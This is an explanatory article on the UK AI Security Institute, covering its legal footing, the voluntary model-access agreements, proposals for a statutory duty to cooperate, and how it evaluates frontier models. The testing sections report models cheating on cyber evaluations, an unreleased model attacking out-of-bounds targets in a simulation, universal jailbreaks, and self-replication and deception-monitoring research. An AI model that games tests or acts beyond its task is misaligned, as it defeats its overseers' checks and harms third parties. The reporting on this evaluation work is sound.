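# The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and whether companies should be legally required to cooperate with it

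## What the institute is and what a duty to cooperate would change

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most capable artificial intelligence models, often before their release. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. It has about 200 staff and had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. It cannot require any company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe it as relying on the goodwill of the companies whose products it examines. The open question in British policy is whether Parliament should replace that goodwill with a legal duty to cooperate.

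### Frontier models, and why a government would test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and work through a long office task, and its developer (the company that trains it) does not know in full what it can do until people try it out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up the institute, acknowledged in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the term was contested. It used the term for the cutting edge of AI, plus narrower systems with a high potential for harm. A research body that picks its own subjects can work with such a loose definition, but a law that puts duties on only some developers needs a line that a court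 could apply.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. Testers might set a model to break into a simulated computer network, or spend days trying to talk it into explaining how to make a weapon. Evaluations produce measurements, and DSIT said they are not pass/fail tests. It also warned that they might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards work. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, because getting past a safeguard proves that it can be done, while a safeguard that holds during testing might still fail if testers had more time.

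In 2023 most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could check the results. DSIT wanted the state to run its own tests, free of commercial pressure. It also argued that no company could run some of the tests, because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work takes knowledge that governments keep secret. Ministers who may one day regulate the technology also need to understand it first.

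Testing before release is useful because the developer can still change the model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies after release, so a finding has to come before then to prevent any harm. Test results also go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a September statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

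### What the institute is in law

No Act of Parliament created the institute, and it has no legal existence apart from DSIT, the government department that houses it. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, a news report from June 2025, called it a DSIT directorate, meaning a division of the department's own staff. In July 2026 the department published a statement of who is responsible for what across its network of separate public bodies, which lists the Met Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but not the institute (DSIT, 2026). Acts of Parliament created some bodies of this kind, often with guarantees of independence, while ministers set up others administratively for convenience. The institute is less separate from its department than either kind.

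The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is also on that list and funds ambitious science, has had its own Act since 2022. The cover of its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) cites the paragraphs of that Act under which the report is laid before Parliament. AISI has no such Act, so it has no list of functions that a minister would have to ask Parliament to change.

On 22 July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham broke up DSIT and shared out its work. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute itself went to the Cabinet Office, the central department that serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. A new AI Taskforce is nearby, in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move brought the institute nearer to power, but it also showed how insecure the institute is, since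 a Prime Minister who can move a directorate by announcement can shrink or close one in the same way.

The founding document gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on making them safe, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. DSIT made the information-sharing voluntary. It said the institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release. The document worded access to models as a request. The companies had promised access to the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute.

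The institute's subject matter has shifted somewhat since 2023. The plan that year covered misuse, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of human control over AI. When Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the new name to the chair of a Commons committee, he stressed risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on some of the wider agenda, including how AI might influence people and whether models would escape their overseers' control.

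The AI Security Institute is large for a government research team. It has roughly 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, under two equal co-leaders, according to *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026. Its senior scientists include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the developers whose models it tests. By the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute as its chief technology officer, had by then become vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

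The AI Security Institute does not lack money. In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million a year, plus priority use of public supercomputers. Civil Service World had earlier reported a £240 million allocation in the government's 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026.

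In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026) said that the institute had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that its findings led to "tangible changes" before deployment. This is evidence that voluntary access can work. But it comes from the minister responsible, and the answer does not include the number of models that the institute wanted but did not get, or got too late to test properly.

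### Three different proposals

People who want to "put AISI into law" may mean any of three things, and an Act could do one without the others.

The mildest option is to put the institute on a statutory footing, which means Parliament would write its existence and functions into an Act, perhaps with rules on its independence and its reports. The Act would not have to mention developers.

A duty to cooperate would require AI developers to give the institute, or another public body, their models, information about them, or help with testing. That body would have a matching access power, meaning a legal power to demand these things, with a penalty for refusal. Parliament could grant this power without giving the body any say over what happens after it gets access.

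A regulator with power over releases could order a developer to delay a model, fix a fault before releasing it, or keep it off the market. The institute might become that regulator, or it might go on testing and send its findings to one.

*Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British system. It counts the lack of statutory powers to obtain models separately from the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

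### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a Californian developer called Larkfield has finished a model and plans to release it worldwide in six weeks. The model is very good at finding flaws in software. Larkfield has trained it to refuse to attack other people's systems, but a patient user can get it to do so anyway. Larkfield does not know this, and fixing the problem would take ten weeks.

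Today the institute has to ask Larkfield for the model. Larkfield may well agree, because the testing is free and some of the testers know things its own staff do not. Larkfield decides which version they test, for how long, and whether the safeguards are on. If the testers find the hole in the third week, they tell the company, which can postpone the release, add a stopgap filter, or go ahead as planned. The institute can only warn ministers and argue its case. If Larkfield had refused at the outset, the testers could not have started until the model was released, when hackers could start too. And if a customer's copy of the model broke into another firm's network months later while working unattended, Larkfield could keep that from the institute as well.

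If Parliament gave the institute a statutory footing and changed nothing else, Larkfield could still lawfully refuse to cooperate, set terms and ignore findings. Ministers could no longer abolish the institute or rewrite its functions without going back to Parliament, though they could still deprive it of funding. Companies might share information more readily with a body whose confidentiality rules are fixed by statute, but the Act would not compel them to.

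With a duty to cooperate, Larkfield has to give the testers the model before release, in the form and for the length of time the law specifies. The testers find the hole, this time with a legal right to look for it. If the duty covers incidents, Larkfield must also report the later break-in. It can still release the model on the planned day without fixing the hole, but the government can warn hospitals and banks, and Larkfield cannot later claim it didn't know. Ministers would also have to decide how to enforce the duty against a company with its staff and computers abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A fine would only be effective to the extent that a company has British business to lose, and a company that found the duty too heavy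 could leave Britain out of the launch.

Only a regulator could make Larkfield wait the ten weeks, and it would need a standard to do so fairly. Every safeguard can eventually be broken, so the standard would have to specify how much effort that should take. The first of the committee's ten gaps is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or thresholds for risk. The institute's evaluations were not designed to supply a standard either, and a regulator that cleared a model based on them would share the blame if the model then did damage. The institute avoided that position because its founding document left release decisions with the companies.

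A power to stop a release more or less presupposes a duty to cooperate, because a regulator with no right to see models would have to rely on the developer's own account of them. But a country could compel testing and still leave every release decision to the developer. Most of the dispute over a duty to cooperate is about whether compelled testing is worth having without a power to stop releases, given that companies already share a good deal voluntarily.

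### How a proposal becomes law in Britain

An Act of Parliament starts as a bill. The elected House of Commons and the largely appointed House of Lords each debate it in stages, and it becomes law when both have agreed the text and the King has given his assent. A bill's chances depend heavily on who introduces it, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. A government bill usually passes if the government still wants it. A private member's bill, introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister, gets little debating time and seldom becomes law without government help. Its sponsor may mainly want to give ministers a detailed draft to consider.

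The King's Speech opens each session of Parliament, normally about once a year. Ministers write it, and it announces the bills they plan to introduce. A promise in the speech carries political weight but is not legally binding, so the government can publish the bill late or not at all.

Select committees are cross-party parliamentary groups that examine government policy, usually one for each department. They take evidence and publish recommendations. Ministers are expected to reply but may reject the recommendations. Since the reshuffle of departments, the committee behind *Guardrails for growth* examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the institute it wrote about now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

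Parliament could create a duty on AI developers without an AI bill. Members can try to amend a bill on a related subject, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Narayan described in September 2026 as strengthening the defences of services like health, energy and transport. In the Lords they usually do this at report stage, when the whole House goes back over a bill after the detailed committee debate and votes on changes. Governments lose votes more often in the Lords than in the Commons. A defeat is seldom final, because the Commons can remove the amendment and send the bill back, but it forces ministers to defend their position or offer a concession.

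Even an Act may leave important details undecided. Parliament often passes a framework and lets ministers fill in the details later through regulations. These have the force of law, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject them whole. An Act could require developers of "specified" models to cooperate with testing, and leave a minister to specify the models. Until the minister did, no developer would have a duty to cooperate under the Act.

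## 2023 to mid-2024: the promise of access at Bletchley and the first disputes

### From taskforce to institute

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper setting out its plan to regulate AI lightly, leaving it to existing regulators such as those for medicines and data protection. The New Statesman described the approach as a way to encourage AI firms to base themselves in Britain. A month later Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and his technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair.

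Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023, and got each of them to agree to give the government their latest models before release so that the taskforce could test them for dangers. DSIT later described the pledge as "priority access", which is vaguer because it could include access given only after a model's release.

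The taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while DSIT's policy staff kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and building national capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The institute's main job was therefore testing, and it relied on a pledge that three companies had made to the taskforce for models to test.

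### Why ministers chose agreement over law

Six days after the summit, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford explained why the government did not want to leave testing to the companies. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, mostly in-house. He thought this was responsible, but possible only because OpenAI had no serious rival at the time. If a company had competitors, every month it spent testing would be a month without customers. He expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times the investment, and said that neither the government nor their makers could predict what they would be able to do.

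All of this could equally be an argument for a law. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill for the King's Speech of November 2023, but the speech did not include one. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, confirmed to the committee that none would come in that session, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Mian said this was because the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. But his examples were the data protection and competition regulators, and neither was responsible for testing general-purpose models before release. He had told the same MPs that the gap was in safety. The government was filling that gap with researchers and money, and had decided to do without legal powers for the time being.

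Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, gave a fuller defence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee later that month (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said the government had no philosophical objection to legislation, but that the knowledge needed for a frontier AI law did not yet exist anywhere. He argued that voluntary testing would supply some of that knowledge and keep the industry cooperative. He suspected that binding requirements would come eventually. Lizzie Greenhalgh, one of his officials, added that the institute could start work immediately under a voluntary scheme, while legislation takes time. I find no easy answer to that last argument in the critics' writing of the time. The next models were due within months, and an Act would probably have arrived after them.

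The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a business would face if it declined the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that if the business had broken no existing rule, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly. The voluntary scheme therefore had a threat of law behind it, but the threat could work only if someone outside the government and the companies could find out when a company had refused.

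Critics doubted the whole approach. That November, Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, co-wrote a Guardian article, *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth*, calling for effective legislation instead of letting the big technology companies lead. Sunak kept to his position, telling Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because the companies were working well with the London testers. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The two remarks are consistent if, as he apparently thought, a government can check companies' work without the power to demand access to it.

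### What governments and companies endorsed at Bletchley Park

The summit produced two texts that people often confuse. The better known is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* of 1 November, which 28 countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed. In it, governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing. But it was a declaration by countries, not companies, and Clifford told MPs that it created no formal obligations even for the countries.

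The testing agreement came out of a smaller session the next day. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union took part. The companies listed were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Officials spoke of nine companies, although the list has ten names. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that year, and Britain added Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford said the organisers had never planned to include China in this session, because the session concerned intrusive security testing among countries that already cooperated on security.

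The outcome was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), an unsigned "chair's statement" giving the host's account of what the participants had agreed. The governments and companies recognised the importance of collaborating to test "the next generation" of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", and that developers were responsible for running safety tests and finding technical ways to deal with the risks. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, and planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used. All the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice.

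The sentence on governments' role covered outside evaluations only of models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other friendly governments "as appropriate". This limit was important for Britain because most of the companies in the room were American. The wording made the US government mainly responsible for ensuring that someone tested their models, with the British government as a partner where appropriate. Another sentence preserved governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but did not give them a right to test any models.

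The statement also left most practical questions open. It called for testing before and after release but set no deadline for giving testers a model, so a developer could hand one over the day before launch. It did not define "frontier" or "next generation". It also did not specify what should happen if a test revealed a problem, beyond developers' general responsibility to deal with risks. In the institute's founding document, published the same day, DSIT said it was still developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings.

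Clifford's evidence goes further than the statement on how deep the access should go. He said the principle was that governments should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. Testers would use a chatbot if the public would, and they had to be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) if customers could. If the model's weights (its trained parameters) were to be released openly, they needed to test the full model. At that stage the institute was not asking companies for the weights, because the public would not have them either. For a chatbot, this meant testers would get earlier access to roughly what a paying customer would see. The institute had secured one special protection, "logging-free" access, under which companies would not use the testers' questions in any future model.

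These details were part of separate contracts between the institute and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Clifford said the parties were still negotiating the contracts, which he called "hugely complex" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. A week after the summit, the only specific terms of access were in these unfinished contracts.

### How the agreement grew in the telling

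The UK government described something firmer in its press release, which announced that governments and major AI organisations had agreed "a plan for safety testing". UKTN's *Rishi Sunak announces AI model test plan* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* told the law firm's clients that government officials would examine the companies' models.

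On 9 November Donelan told the Commons that the summit had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" and called it a game changer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). A written account to Parliament the same day was worded slightly differently, saying that Britain had "welcomed commitments" from the companies to work with the institute to allow testing before deployment (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By the end of the month Camrose was telling peers that the largest AI companies had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models". Clifford, the official closest to the negotiations, was more careful. He too said that the companies had agreed to testing before release, but he told MPs that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory "they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

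In the chair's statement, no company promises to give the institute a model. The companies may have said more at the summit than the statement records, and the ministers' accounts are some evidence that they did. But MPs and journalists had only those accounts to rely on.

### The disputes of early 2024

The first disagreement to reach the newspapers was about how the tests would run. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted the institute to move faster and explain its testing. They asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). The chair's statement had not settled either point, and companies need to know both to plan a launch date.

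The government answered that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and that, where it found risks, it would expect them "to take any relevant action ahead of launching". Google DeepMind said it was working with the institute on robust evaluations and best practice, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reported these responses. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported that Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, defended the testing by pointing to what the companies had agreed to.

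The government's reply went beyond what the companies had endorsed. It expected them to fix faults before launch, which comes close to a condition of release, and the institute had no role in setting such conditions. According to techUK (2024), the industry's trade body, the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. That is a sensible precaution, but it left companies to prepare for tests without knowing how long they would take or what they would cover.

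The next dispute was over whether companies had given access at all. On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in the Commons that leading developers were about to release new models. He asked Donelan to confirm that the institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and to say whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, in line with the agreement, but she would not name them, saying that was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024).

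Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model (Gemini) before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given it access to unreleased models. The committee repeated this in its report the following month and did not include any explanation from the companies. Donelan had already refused to name models, so the government could not easily rebut the story without abandoning that position.

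The institute did have results to publish, but they came from publicly available frontier models. Its *Fourth progress report*, published in May, announced tests of these models carried out in April. Ministers were also working on the home-country problem. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement, signed that spring, for Britain and the United States to test models jointly and share access to them. The one joint exercise the two institutes planned was on a publicly accessible model, so the agreement did not yet help with unreleased ones.

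### The committee's demand for names

Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. With a general election approaching, the MPs addressed their recommendations to the next government. They praised the institute for recruiting researchers quickly and for its part in the international debate, but were "concerned by suggestions" that it had been unable to get access to the unreleased models the government had set it up to test. If true, they wrote, this would undermine its mission and its ability to increase public trust.

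The committee asked the government to publish two lists. The first would cover the models that the institute had tested before deployment, with what the tests involved, a summary of the findings, and any changes that developers had made or declined to make. The second would cover the models that the institute had failed to obtain, with the reasons. If a developer had refused access, the government should name it and publish its reasons for refusing. Clark said the next government should "publicly name any AI developers who do not submit their models" (National Technology News, *MPs say government must ‘fundamentally change’ the way it thinks about AI*). The committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

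Publishing names would have been easy and needed no Act. It would also have made Camrose's threat more credible, because Parliament would have known who had refused. But the institute depended on the goodwill of the companies it would be naming, and a developer that expected public criticism over one model might offer less access to the next. The committee did not discuss this risk. It also had little evidence that any company had refused. Its concern rested on a single press report, so it hedged, writing that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. Its press release, as republished by WiredGov, omitted the word "reported". The government did not reply until January 2025, after Labour had taken office.

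### What the Seoul commitments added

A week before the committee's report, on 21 May 2024, sixteen developers made a new set of promises at the follow-up summit in Seoul. The eight Frontier AI Safety Commitments addressed the "severe risks" of the most advanced AI. They were more specific than the Bletchley statement, and this time the companies made them in their own name. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarised their three intended outcomes: developers would identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for developing and deploying them safely, and make their approach to safety "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

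A company could meet all three outcomes by doing its own testing well and explaining its approach to governments, without giving the institute a model before release. Seoul therefore made it easier to hold companies to their own safety plans but did little to settle the argument over access. The commitments were also voluntary. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that by September 2025 civil society groups were accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its 2024 promises. According to Politico, Google DeepMind had been the most forthcoming company with the institute the year before.

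### Did the companies break a promise?

The companies' conduct was consistent with the chair's statement, which records a shared ambition to collaborate and acknowledges that testing should happen before deployment. The statement makes governments responsible for ensuring that outside tests take place, chiefly the governments of the countries where the models are made. An American developer could therefore have refused the institute outright without contradicting it. Politico's report also concerned models that were still unreleased, so the companies in principle still had time to provide them.

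The 2023 pledge is a better basis for complaint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made it specifically to the British government, and if Time's account is right, it covered their latest models before release. In that case, OpenAI or Anthropic would have broken the pledge by launching a model without giving that access. The case against Meta is weaker because it was not one of the three. The case against the others is still incomplete, because the public wording was "priority access" and the contracts that would have defined it were still under negotiation in November 2023.

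Ministers told Parliament that the companies had "all agreed to hand over" their models. If so, three of them were failing to do so five months later, by Politico's account. The February reports partly support the ministers, because they describe companies that accepted they had volunteered for testing but were arguing over the terms. I think the most likely explanation is that the companies had agreed to the idea of testing before release, ministers reported this as an agreement to deliver models, and the two sides discovered the difference when launches came near. Later events also fit delay better than refusal. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, including one from OpenAI.

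Camrose had said that a refusal would be evidence for moving quickly to regulate. In the weeks before the Seoul summit, an MP accused the government of acting too slowly on safeguards for the most advanced models. Donelan replied, in another exchange on Parallel Parliament, that the institute was testing models before and after deployment and that "we will not rush to legislate". Because she would not say which models the institute had tested, MPs could not tell whether any company had already refused.

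## How the institute tests a model, from the first published tests to 2026

The institute's first published tests, in May 2024, were all on public models. That November, the institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pooled results from two years of testing. In 2026 the institute published detailed results for named models every couple of months.

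A test before release follows roughly the same steps each time. The institute and the developer agree terms, and the developer provides a model. The testers choose their tests, run them, and compare the scores with those of people and earlier models. Then they report to the developer and sometimes publish. What they can find out at every step depends on what the developer has given them.

### Agreeing terms and receiving the model

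The institute and the developer must first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. AISI receives what it calls API access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its development. With API access, the testers' computers send requests to the model over a connection, so the developer does not have to hand over the weights and can end the test by closing the connection.

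The security terms used to be mainly about protecting company secrets. They now also have to stop the model from acting outside the test, because agents in one of the institute's cyber tests attacked real targets in 2026. The AI Security Institute described changes to its testing environment that October and said work remained. In its latest cyber test, the models had no internet access. This makes a test safer but less realistic, since a real attacker's model could look things up online.

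The most basic form of access is to the product customers get. Testers need it to judge safeguards, because the refusals and filters are in place, but it is a poor way to measure ability. If a model refuses to plan an attack, testers learn little about whether it could have planned one. To find out, they need a version with reduced safeguards, which only the developer can supply while the weights are private. OpenAI has confirmed that outside testers used such versions of its models in cyber evaluations, and that these did not reflect ordinary deployment.

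Fine-tuning is a deeper form of access that can bring out abilities clever prompting does not, and a determined attacker might use it. Matt Clifford told MPs in 2023 that testers should be able to fine-tune a model wherever customers could. Two years later AISI said that it often had no access to fine-tuning, and that this was one reason it might be underestimating what models can do. The two statements are compatible if customers could not fine-tune those models either, but then the Bletchley principle of testing what the public gets was too narrow for measuring dangerous abilities.

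Some tests need access to a model's internal activity, which a tester who can only send requests and read replies does not have. AISI has tried probes, small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in that activity. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read only the model's written output and reasoning got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated job.

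Other evidence is in the company's records. When DSIT planned the institute in 2023, it expected tests of AI's effects on society to draw partly on usage data and incident reports. For the Trends Report, the institute surveyed 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the previous year. It also studied public Reddit posts and more than 1,000 public tools for connecting AI agents to financial services. These methods are sensible for researchers who cannot see the companies' logs, but they depend on what people remember or choose to post.

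The institute can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission once the weights are public. It can remove the safeguards and examine the model's internal workings, but its findings come too late to change that release.

### Choosing the tests

#### Biology and chemistry

The biology and chemistry tests first measure knowledge. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best models were beating the biology experts' score by about 60% in relative terms, which works out at a score of roughly 61%.

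In longer tasks, models must write a protocol, a step-by-step plan for laboratory work, because knowing a subject doesn't guarantee useful advice in the laboratory. AI graders mark each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI checked the scale by having some protocols verified in a real laboratory. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. They also outdo experts at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed. The best model scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the expert baseline of 44%.

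The most direct way to test whether a model would help a dangerous amateur is to have amateurs use it. In one AISI study, non-experts used either frontier models or the internet alone to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are not probabilities, so if one in ten people in the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean about one in three in the AI group. Such studies need volunteers and time, so they are hard to fit in before a model's release.

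#### Cyber and other agent tasks

Most of the cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a suite of 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level is for people with some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest is for experts with at least ten years' experience in the field. Each task tests a skill in isolation, so a model that passes may still be unable to carry out a whole attack.

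The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out dozens of steps in order and recover when one fails. The model works as an agent, meaning it takes actions with software tools instead of only answering questions.

The institute also tests agents on long tasks other than hacking. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of its software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Another set of tasks, RepliBench, covers what a model would have to do to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing time or passing an identity check. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tests are simplified versions of real actions, and the models did worst at the later stages, such as keeping a copy running. The institute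 thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory.

#### Safeguards

In a safeguard test, specialists try to get a model to give answers that the developer's rules forbid. AISI measures how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested. For requests about biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

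That progress was in biology, where companies have put in most of the effort, and AISI found progress much patchier elsewhere. General ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models in one public competition resisted attack. The companies' investment in defences seemed to matter far more. A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily enable a crime, since the forbidden answer might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

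#### Behaviour

The remaining tests are about what a model does without being asked. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers told GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. They watched whether it would also attack targets outside the exercise, for instance by tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's usual cyber filters were off because they would have blocked the behaviour under study, so a tester limited to the public product would have learned less about the underlying model. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

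### Running the tests

The institute runs its tests with Inspect, software it wrote and released as open source in April 2024. Inspect gives the model instructions and tools, runs an exchange over many turns, and can have a second model grade the answers. Later additions include sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments where an agent can act without affecting real systems) and tools for reading transcripts. In November 2024 the institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations. Outside researchers can therefore check much of how the institute tests models, although it keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.

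Two of the testers' choices strongly affect the scores. One is the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and break a job into parts. The other is the token budget, which limits how long the model can keep working. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model without changing the model itself, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

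Models perform differently from one attempt to the next, so the testers repeat each task, usually ten times for the Trends Report. If a model solves a task in three of ten attempts, its success rate on that task is 0.3. The overall score is the average of these rates. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be 0.08, or eight percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks would not reduce it much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

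Someone also has to read what the model did, because a model can get the hidden text by an illegitimate shortcut and score a point without showing the skill being tested. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Comparing the scores

To interpret a model's success rate on cyber tasks, the institute looks at how long a human expert would need for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks and that the times for the rest are estimates. The researchers use these times to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite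 and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens on each.

The token cap keeps the comparison with earlier models fair, but it limits the newer ones more because they make better use of a large token budget. With the cap in place, the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that it was doubling every eight months. The new figure changed little when the researchers left out any single model, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, found a similar pace for software tasks.

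By May the task suite was becoming too easy for this measure to work. Only six tasks in the suite took an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The institute could still tell that the newest models were ahead of the trend, but not by how much.

### Reporting and publishing

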